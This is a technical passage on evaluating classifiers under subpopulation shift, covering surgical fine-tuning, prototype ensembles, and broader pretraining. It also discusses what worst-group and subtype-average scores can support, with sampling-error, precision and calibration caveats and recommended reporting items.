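If the last layer is the problem under one shift and the features are the problem under the other, the best layers to retrain should differ. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* by retraining one block of layers at a time and freezing the others. They used a small labelled sample from the test distribution: 850 pictures for Living-17, 1,500 for Entity-30, and 400 each for Waterbirds and CelebA (100 per group).

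| Dataset | No retraining | All layers | Best single block | Location of best block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | Middle |
| Entity-30 | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | Middle |
| Waterbirds | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | Last layer |
| CelebA | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | Last layer |

The paper describes all of these figures as average accuracies, but for Waterbirds and CelebA the first column is more likely to show worst-group accuracy. A classifier that used only the background would get 50% on a balanced Waterbirds test, so an average of 31.7% is implausibly low.

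On Living-17, the advantage over retraining every layer is only 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error. The choice of block mattered much more in a second Living-17 experiment, which used CLIP's image network. Accuracy was 65.6% without retraining, 72.6% after retraining only the last layer, 77.3% after retraining everything, and 86.1% after retraining the third of four blocks. Retraining only the last layer, which worked best on Waterbirds, raised accuracy the least here.

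Lee and colleagues explain the pattern by what changes between the two distributions. In Waterbirds, the birds and backgrounds look the same as before and only their relation to the label changes, so correcting the last layer is enough. In Living-17, the class has to include animals with different visible features, which the network forms in earlier layers. In a controlled experiment that supports the general idea, the team added noise to the parameters of one block of a trained network, then retrained different blocks. When the noise was in the first block, retraining that block gave 92.5% accuracy, while retraining the last layer gave 33.7%.

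FMoW, the satellite dataset, lies between the two cases because it combines known regions with later years. Retraining the last three blocks of a CLIP network with 62 labelled African images raised accuracy in Africa from 35.5% to 44.9%, while retraining only the last layer gave 36.9%. This fits the earlier evidence that the loss in Africa came mainly from changes within the region. The difference was much smaller for a larger CLIP network with a different optimizer, where both methods gave about 52%.

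A developer who doesn't know which shift to expect could use one of the paper's automatic rules, which gives larger updates to layers whose gradients are large relative to their parameters. This rule did at least as well as retraining the whole model on all four datasets in the table, with gains of up to 1.3 points.

All these results depend on labelled test examples, so they concern adapting a model to new kinds after the developer has found some of them. The ResNet-50 in the table had also learned the test subtypes from ImageNet, which probably explains much of its 80.7% on Living-17 before retraining.

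### Methods that improved both kinds of score

*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that one remedy can help with both shifts. Its method, DPE, replaces a network's last layer with 15 small classifiers. Each classifier has a prototype for every class, which is a point in the network's feature space, and favours the class whose prototype is nearest to the input's features. DPE then averages the 15 sets of probabilities to make its prediction.

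The classifiers would be of little use if they all learned the same rule, so DPE trains them one after another and penalizes each new prototype for resembling earlier ones of the same class. It also gives each classifier a different random sample of held-out data, with equal numbers from each class. If one classifier relied on a dog's coat and another on the shape of its muzzle, the second could still recognise a breed with an unfamiliar coat.

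The table gives worst-group accuracy without group labels, first for a network with standard training and then for one trained longer on more varied pictures. The second number in each pair is the score with DPE.

| Dataset | Standard training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% → 91.0% | 77.9% → 94.1% |
| CelebA | 57.6% → 81.9% | 66.5% → 84.6% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% → 69.9% | 69.4% → 68.9% |
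| ImageNetBG | 76.8% → 87.9% | 86.4% → 88.1% |
| NICO++ | 35.0% → 50.0% | 33.3% → 50.0% |
| Living-17 | 48.0% → 54.0% | 53.3% → 63.0% |

DPE improved the scores for known groups on Waterbirds and CelebA, as well as all three scores for missing attributes or subtypes. On ImageNetBG, though, longer training alone raised accuracy by 9.6 points, and DPE added only 1.7 more.

DPE trains its final classifiers on the validation set, which contains the groups missing from training, so its gain on NICO++ is weak evidence that it helps with unseen groups. The scores also take a few round values, such as 33.3% and 50.0%, and do not vary between runs. This suggests that the worst group has only a handful of test pictures, so a few correct answers could produce the whole gain.

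On Living-17, DPE appears to train its new classifiers only on seen subtypes. To and colleagues kept SubpopBench's division of the data, in which the validation pictures seem to come from the same 34 subtypes as the training pictures. But unlike SubpopBench, they started from a pretrained ResNet-50. If it was pretrained on ImageNet-1K, the benchmark's default, it had already been trained on the test subtypes, and DPE may have helped by making better use of features the network had already learned from them.

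An ensemble of the same number of ordinary linear layers did clearly worse on Living-17 and ImageNetBG, so averaging alone does not explain the gains. To and colleagues have no formal theory of why diverse prototypes help. Repeating the Living-17 experiment with a network trained well from random parameters would show whether the 9.7-point gain extends to breeds the network has never seen.

### Broader pretraining as a common remedy

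Pretraining on more varied pictures can also raise both kinds of score. *Change is Hard* compares versions of the vision transformer ViT-B with different pretraining. The table shows worst-group accuracy after ordinary training on each dataset, without group labels:

| Pretraining data | Number of pictures | Waterbirds | CheXpert | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 1.2 million | 49.4% | 40.4% | 33.3% |
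| ImageNet-21K | 14 million | 69.9% | 47.5% | 50.0% |
| SWAG (Instagram pictures with hashtags) | 3.6 billion | 82.7% | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| LAION-2B (web pictures with captions) | 2.3 billion | 45.2% | 49.2% | 30.0% |

Going from ImageNet-1K to SWAG raised accuracy by 33 points on Waterbirds and 17 on NICO++. LAION-2B gave lower scores than ImageNet-1K on both datasets, so the quantity of data doesn't fully explain the gain. The LAION-2B comparison also changes the training method, from predicting labels or hashtags to matching pictures with captions. For ResNet-50, moving from ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K raised the Waterbirds score from 67.0% to 74.5%, left NICO++ at 40.0%, and lowered CheXpert from 59.2% to 45.3%.

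On Waterbirds, balancing can achieve part of the gain that SWAG pretraining gives. After balancing with DFR, the ImageNet-1K transformer reached 81.2%, almost as high as the SWAG transformer without DFR. With both SWAG pretraining and DFR, the score was 88.6%.

A test on known groups is valid whether or not pretraining included similar pictures. A developer who wants to recognise waterbirds over land can count the improvement whatever its source. For unseen kinds the source matters, because the pretraining data may include the missing kinds, as appears to have happened in Kumar and colleagues' BREEDS experiments. More varied data can still be a good practical remedy for both shifts, even where it works by turning unseen kinds into seen ones.

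## What each kind of test result allows one to claim

Broader pretraining raised scores on both Waterbirds and NICO++, and a developer could cite either result to describe a model as "robust to subpopulation shift". The two scores support different claims, and each claim depends on some premises that the test can't check.

### From a score to a claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, apply ideas from psychological and educational testing to AI. In that field, validity depends on the claim drawn from a test, so the same test can support one claim but not another. They distinguish a criterion, which a test can measure directly, such as accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a certain textbook, from a construct, which is abstract, such as mathematical reasoning. A high score on olympiad problems is fair evidence about the textbook questions but much weaker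 evidence about reasoning in general, because the claim about reasoning goes further beyond what the test measured.

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) separates four levels of measurement: a broad idea, its exact definition, the instrument and the resulting measurements. WILDS and BREEDS share the broad idea of robustness to subpopulation shift but define it differently. If a classifier does well on one and badly on the other, both measurements can be correct.

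Take a worst-group accuracy of 91% on Waterbirds. Someone might draw any of these conclusions from it:

1. The classifier gets at least about 91% right on any mix of the four kinds of composite picture.
2. It gets at least about 91% right on natural photographs of the same birds.
3. It is robust to subpopulation shift.

Only the first stays close to the measurement. The second assumes that birds pasted onto backgrounds are as easy to recognise as birds photographed there, and the third doesn't specify any test distribution. Salaudeen and colleagues stress that a score can support a narrow claim even when it can't support a broad one. For any claim, they ask whether the test covers the relevant cases and whether its results carry over to the setting of the claim. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), on the evaluation of AI agents, notes that AI researchers have given limited attention to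 whether tests measure what they are supposed to measure.

### The floor for known groups

Under a frequency shift, the worst-group accuracy w is a floor for every mix of the listed groups, because a weighted average can't be lower than its lowest entry. To apply that floor to real use, a developer has to assume three things:

- Completeness: every example in use belongs to exactly one listed group.
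- Stability: the classifier is as accurate on each group in use as it is on that group in the test distribution.
- Precision: the test set is large enough for the measured accuracies to be close to the true ones.

Completeness often fails by a little. If a share ε of the examples comes from unlisted groups, on which the accuracy is u, then

accuracy in use = (1 − ε) · (accuracy on the listed groups) + ε · u ≥ (1 − ε) · w

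The inequality allows for the possibility that the classifier gets every unlisted example wrong. With w = 80% and ε = 10%, the floor is 0.9 × 80 = 72%. Some knowledge about the unlisted examples raises it:

| Share from unlisted groups | Floor, nothing known about them | Floor, at least 50% of them right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 1% | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| 5% | 76.0% | 78.5% |
| 10% | 72.0% | 77.0% |
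| 20% | 64.0% | 74.0% |
| 50% | 40.0% | 65.0% |

A developer who needs 75% accuracy and knows nothing about the unlisted examples can therefore tolerate an unlisted share of at most 1 − 75/80, or 6.25%. Estimating that share takes less work than measuring accuracy, because it only requires checking whether each example fits a listed group. If 300 randomly chosen examples from actual use all fit, the unlisted share is probably below 1%.

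Adding a group called "everything else" completes the list for the test data, but that group is unlikely to be stable, because its contents can change completely under the same name.

If accuracy on any listed group might be up to δ lower in use than in the test, the floor becomes (1 − ε)(w − δ). With δ = 5 points in the example, it falls from 72% to 67.5%. The value of δ has to come from knowledge of the application, and it can be large. In the CelebA experiment by Jo and colleagues, accuracy on the group "blond men" fell by almost 30 points when the test portraits showed men with glasses.

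When groups overlap, overall accuracy can also fall below worst-group accuracy. Suppose two groups have 100 examples each and share 50 of them, and a classifier gets only the shared ones right. Its accuracy is 50% on each group, but only 33% overall, because it gets 50 of the 150 examples right. The identity groups in CivilComments overlap, so worst-group accuracy on that dataset isn't a floor on accuracy for comments in general. It still directly measures the classifier's accuracy on comments that mention a particular identity.

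### Sampling error in the lowest score

An accuracy p measured on n independent examples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 60% on 50 images, the standard error is about 7 points, so the true accuracy could easily be 50% or 70%.

Taking the lowest of many such scores biases the result downward. Suppose a classifier is truly 60% accurate on every group, with 50 test images in each. The lowest measured score is about 53% on average with four groups, and about 45% with 34. On average, the measured minimum can't exceed the true one, because sampling error can make any group score lowest. The bias is small when one group is much worse than the rest and large when many small groups are about equally hard.

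This makes it risky to compare worst-group scores between datasets. NICO++ has 17,483 test images for 360 groups, or about 49 per group. Even if the images were evenly spread and a classifier were 85% accurate on every group, its lowest measured score would be about 70% by chance. The real groups are uneven in size, which makes the problem worse.

The bias makes the claimed floor too low only on average. If one group is clearly the worst, its measured accuracy is still too high about half the time. A safer floor is the lowest of the lower confidence bounds computed for each group. This floor needs no correction for the number of groups, because it can exceed the true worst-group accuracy only if the bound for the worst group is too high, which happens about 5% of the time. For a group with a measured accuracy of 80% on 180 examples, the standard error is 3 points and the one-sided 95% bound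 is about 75%. If that is the lowest bound and 10% of examples come from unlisted groups, the floor is about 68%, compared with 80% for the raw score.

Choosing the best of several classifiers by their test scores creates the opposite bias. If 20 classifiers were equally good and made independent errors, and each score had a standard error of 3 points, the highest score would be almost 6 points too high on average. Classifiers tested on the same images make some of the same errors, which reduces this bias. Testing the chosen classifier on a fresh test set removes it.

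### What an average over unseen subtypes estimates

BREEDS results normally give the average accuracy over held-out subtypes. This average directly measures performance on those subtypes. But researchers hold them out to learn about subtypes that no one has tested, which requires treating the held-out subtypes as a sample.

The sample then consists of subtypes, and their number matters more than the number of images. The Living-17 test of Su and colleagues has 1,700 images of unseen animals but only 34 subtypes, with about 50 images of each. A hundred more pictures of papillons would improve the estimate for papillons but add no information about breeds outside the test.

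The last column shows how much this matters, assuming that each test drew its subtypes at random and that individual subtypes vary by the same amount on every dataset. That amount is 24 points, the standard deviation of ResNet-50's accuracy on unseen subtypes across the 25 superclasses of ImageNet-25.

| Dataset | Unseen subtypes | Test images of them | Standard error, counting images | Standard error, counting subtypes |
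|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 34 | 1,700 | 1.2 points | 4.2 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 40 | 4,000 | 0.8 points | 3.9 points |
| Non-living-26 | 52 | 2,600 | 1.0 points | 3.4 points |
| iNaturalist | 3,427 | 34,000 | 0.3 points | 0.5 points |

For Living-17, the error is more than three times as large as an estimate based on the number of images. A two-point difference between two methods could be real for these 34 subtypes and still reverse on another 34. The assumed standard deviation is only a rough guide. If the claim covers only new kinds of the same 17 animals, differences between those animals no longer contribute to the error, so it may be smaller. Retraining on several other random splits would measure the error directly.

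All this depends on new subtypes resembling a random draw from the same pool as the tested ones. BREEDS assigns subtypes to training and test at random, but its pool contains only classes from the standard ImageNet list, so a rare breed outside that list belongs to another pool. The average also weights every tested subtype equally. If most of the dogs a classifier is used on belong to one new breed, the average over many breeds is a poor guide to its accuracy on them.

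An average accuracy does not guarantee a minimum accuracy for any single subtype. The average is 60% if half of the subtypes score 100% and the other half score 20%. If the average over the tested subtypes is A, at most a share (1 − A)/(1 − t) of them can have an accuracy of t or less. For example, when A is 90%, up to a fifth of the subtypes could have an accuracy of 50% or less.

The individual scores allow a slightly stronger claim. If 34 subtypes are a simple random draw, a 35th from the same pool has at most a 1-in-35 chance (about 3%) of being harder than all of them. A new subtype will therefore probably score no lower than the lowest of the 34, as long as each score is precise. Among the next hundred, at least one will probably score lower. Living-17 takes two test subtypes from each superclass instead of using a simple random draw, so the 3% is approximate there.

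### Averages can reverse a ranking

Developers often use a test to choose between classifiers, and need to know whether the one with the higher average is also better on the examples they care about. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found large sets of test examples on which classifiers with higher averages tend to do worse.

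They trained hundreds or thousands of models for each dataset and recorded which test examples each one got right. Models that were more accurate on the training distribution were usually more accurate on the shifted test data too. An algorithm then searched the shifted data for a subset of a given size where the correlation between the two accuracies was as negative as possible. They used some of the models for the search and others to check the result.

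| Dataset | Models | Shifted test examples | Largest subset found with a correlation below −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| CivilComments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| PACS (objects in several art styles) | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the whole test set and −0.60 on the selected 55,000. It stayed strongly positive on random subsets. It was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the negative correlation.

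The search was designed to find the subset with the most negative correlation, so the subset's size doesn't show how often a typical user would meet such examples. A negative correlation also doesn't mean that accuracy is low. But it is good evidence against assuming that higher average accuracy means higher accuracy on every large part of the data. The selected X-rays were hard to describe as a group. 68% of them had a label for "other" pleural conditions, but so did 61% of the full set. Someone listing groups in advance would probably have missed them.

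Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make a related objection in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*. They argue that many benchmarks contain no shift that makes a shortcut harmful. A classifier can rely on the shortcut and still score well on these benchmarks, so a high score is not evidence that it has learned to do without the shortcut.

### Comparing the metrics

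| Metric | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | A floor for mixes of the listed groups | Unlisted groups, false alarms |
| Average target accuracy | Expected accuracy on further subtypes from the same pool | The accuracy on any single subtype |
| Target-to-source ratio | The share of accuracy that carries over to new subtypes | Whether accuracy is high at all |
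| Worst-case precision | How far users can trust the least reliable predicted class, at the tested proportions | Other proportions |
| Calibration error | Whether average confidence can be taken at face value on the tested mix | Other mixes, the order of confidence scores |

The target-to-source ratio divides accuracy on unseen subtypes by accuracy on seen ones. It separates the loss caused by new subtypes from general weakness, but it can be higher for a less accurate classifier. On iNaturalist, AlexNet had a ratio of 89% and ConvNeXt-T had 88%, although ConvNeXt-T was more accurate on unseen species (69.6% against 61.2%). A classifier that guesses at random has a ratio of about 100%, so the ratio means little without the two accuracies.

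Worst-case precision measures errors that worst-group accuracy can miss. In medicine, a low worst-group accuracy can mean that the classifier misses many sick patients, while low precision means that many of the patients it flags are healthy. Here is an invented case with 500 sick patients among 10,000, before and after a developer lowers the threshold for flagging someone:

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
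|---|---|---|
| Sick patients recognised | 60% | 85% |
| Healthy patients recognised | 98% | 85% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 85% |
| Correctly flagged / wrongly flagged | 300 / 190 | 425 / 1,425 |
| Precision for "sick" | 61% | 23% |

Worst-group accuracy rises by 25 points, while more than three-quarters of the alarms are now false. *Change is Hard* reports the same pattern across trained models, with a strong negative linear correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision on the datasets it plots. The paper calls the trade-off fundamental, which seems too strong as a general rule. Moving a threshold trades one kind of error for another, but a classifier with better features can improve both scores. The finding is still a good reason to report both scores, especially in medicine.

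Precision also lacks the lower bound that accuracy has. With the lower threshold, the precision for "sick" is 59% if a fifth of the patients are sick and 5% if one in a hundred is. It approaches zero as the disease becomes rarer, even though the accuracy on each group stays at 85%. A worst-case precision from a balanced test set therefore can't be carried over to a population with different proportions.

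Calibration can also change with the proportions. Suppose a classifier reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right on 92% of a large group and 52% of a small one. At a 95/5 split its accuracy is 90%, so its calibration error is zero. At 50/50 its accuracy is 72%, and the error is 18 points. Good calibration on the training mix can hide severe overconfidence on a rare group. Nor does a good calibration score on seen subtypes show that a network is well calibrated on unseen ones, where networks tend to be overconfident.

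Calibration also differs from the ability to pick out wrong answers. To measure that ability, Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). This is the classifier's error rate on the inputs where it is most confident, averaged over all possible confidence cut-offs, so lower is better. Su and colleagues found that ResNet-50's AURC rose from 0.014 on seen subtypes to 0.248 on unseen ones for Living-17, and from 0.058 to 0.136 for iNaturalist. Part of the increase comes from lower accuracy and part from a worse ranking of answers by confidence, which temperature scaling isn't designed to correct.

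Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a number that shows whether an average represents the parts of a benchmark. Their measure, HARMONY, starts from the share w_i of each part, its accuracy a_i and the overall accuracy μ:

p_i ∝ w_i · exp(−((a_i − μ)/b)²)

HARMONY = −Σ_i p_i · log p_i / log k

The p_i sum to one, k is the number of parts, and b sets how quickly a part loses weight as its accuracy moves away from the average. The result is between 0 and 1. Across 19 language-model benchmarks and 36 models, benchmarks with low HARMONY tended to give less stable averages. Removing similar questions from overrepresented parts changed accuracy substantially on the medical benchmark PubMedQA, while accuracy on the reading test BoolQ stayed comparatively stable.

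HARMONY can't replace the group scores. If two equally large groups have accuracies of 96% and 57%, they are equally far from the average, so HARMONY is 1, its highest value. If a classifier is equally accurate on two groups that make up 95% and 5% of the data, HARMONY is only 0.29. Uzunoğlu and colleagues present HARMONY as a diagnostic of one benchmark and distinguish it from robustness to an outside shift.

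### One invented classifier, two tests

In an invented example, a developer trains the same network twice, with different settings, to tell dogs from cats. The training data contain two breeds of each animal, and the subtype test uses two other breeds of each. A classifier passes the frequency test if its accuracy is at least 80% on every seen breed, and passes the subtype test if its average accuracy on the unseen breeds is at least 80%.

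| Breed | In training? | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | Yes | 96% | 97% |
| Terrier | Yes | 90% | 70% |
| Siamese cat | Yes | 94% | 95% |
| Persian cat | Yes | 91% | 94% |
| Dalmatian | No | 55% | 88% |
| Beagle | No | 70% | 92% |
| Maine Coon | No | 75% | 90% |
| Sphynx cat | No | 40% | 82% |
| Worst seen breed | | 90% | 70% |
| Average over unseen breeds | | 60% | 88% |

Run A passes the frequency test but fails the subtype test, and run B does the reverse. Run A may fail because it relies on coat texture, which identifies all four training breeds but leads to errors on a smooth-haired Dalmatian or a hairless Sphynx. Run B may fail because it relies on the muzzle and ears, which are clearly visible in most breeds but hidden by long fur on many of the terriers.

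An ordinary test, with the same mix of pictures as the training set, would hardly distinguish run A from run B. If half of the pictures show cats, split evenly between the breeds, and 95% of the dogs are poodles, run A is 94.1% accurate and run B is 95.1% accurate.

A boarding kennel that takes only the four known breeds, in changing proportions, should prefer run A. Its accuracy on them is at least 90%, or at least 81% overall if one animal in ten belongs to another breed. A shelter that expects many new breeds has more reason to prefer run B, but four unseen breeds are a small sample. If they are a random draw and breed accuracies roughly follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for average accuracy over further breeds is about 81% to 95% for run B and 35% to 85% for run A. Run A's interval includes the pass mark, so the developer can say that run A failed on the four unseen breeds, but not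 that it would fail on most others.

### What a report should state

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviews 52 studies of how to evaluate AI systems and finds agreement that reporting is weak. For subpopulation shift, reporting six items would let readers work out which claims a score supports. The examples describe run A, which is invented.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | The property that defines the groups, whether they overlap, and the share of examples that fit none | Breed, no overlap, every test picture assigned |
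| Support | The number of training examples from each test group, and why any group has none | 9,500 poodles, 500 terriers, 5,000 of each seen cat breed, the other four breeds withheld on purpose |
| Proportions | The mix in training, in the test and, if known, in use | Terriers 5% of training dogs and 50% of seen test dogs, unknown in use |
| Pretraining data | The datasets used before training, and whether they contain the test groups | None, random starting parameters |
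| Metric | The exact score, the results for each group and the threshold or rule for choosing the model | Lowest accuracy on a seen breed and average accuracy on unseen breeds, model chosen on held-out pictures of seen breeds |
| Number of groups | The number of seen and unseen groups, and the test examples in each | Four seen and four unseen breeds, 500 pictures of each |

Pretraining data is the easiest thing to overlook, because the usual definitions don't mention it. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of domain generalization requires an unseen test domain but does not address pretrained weights.
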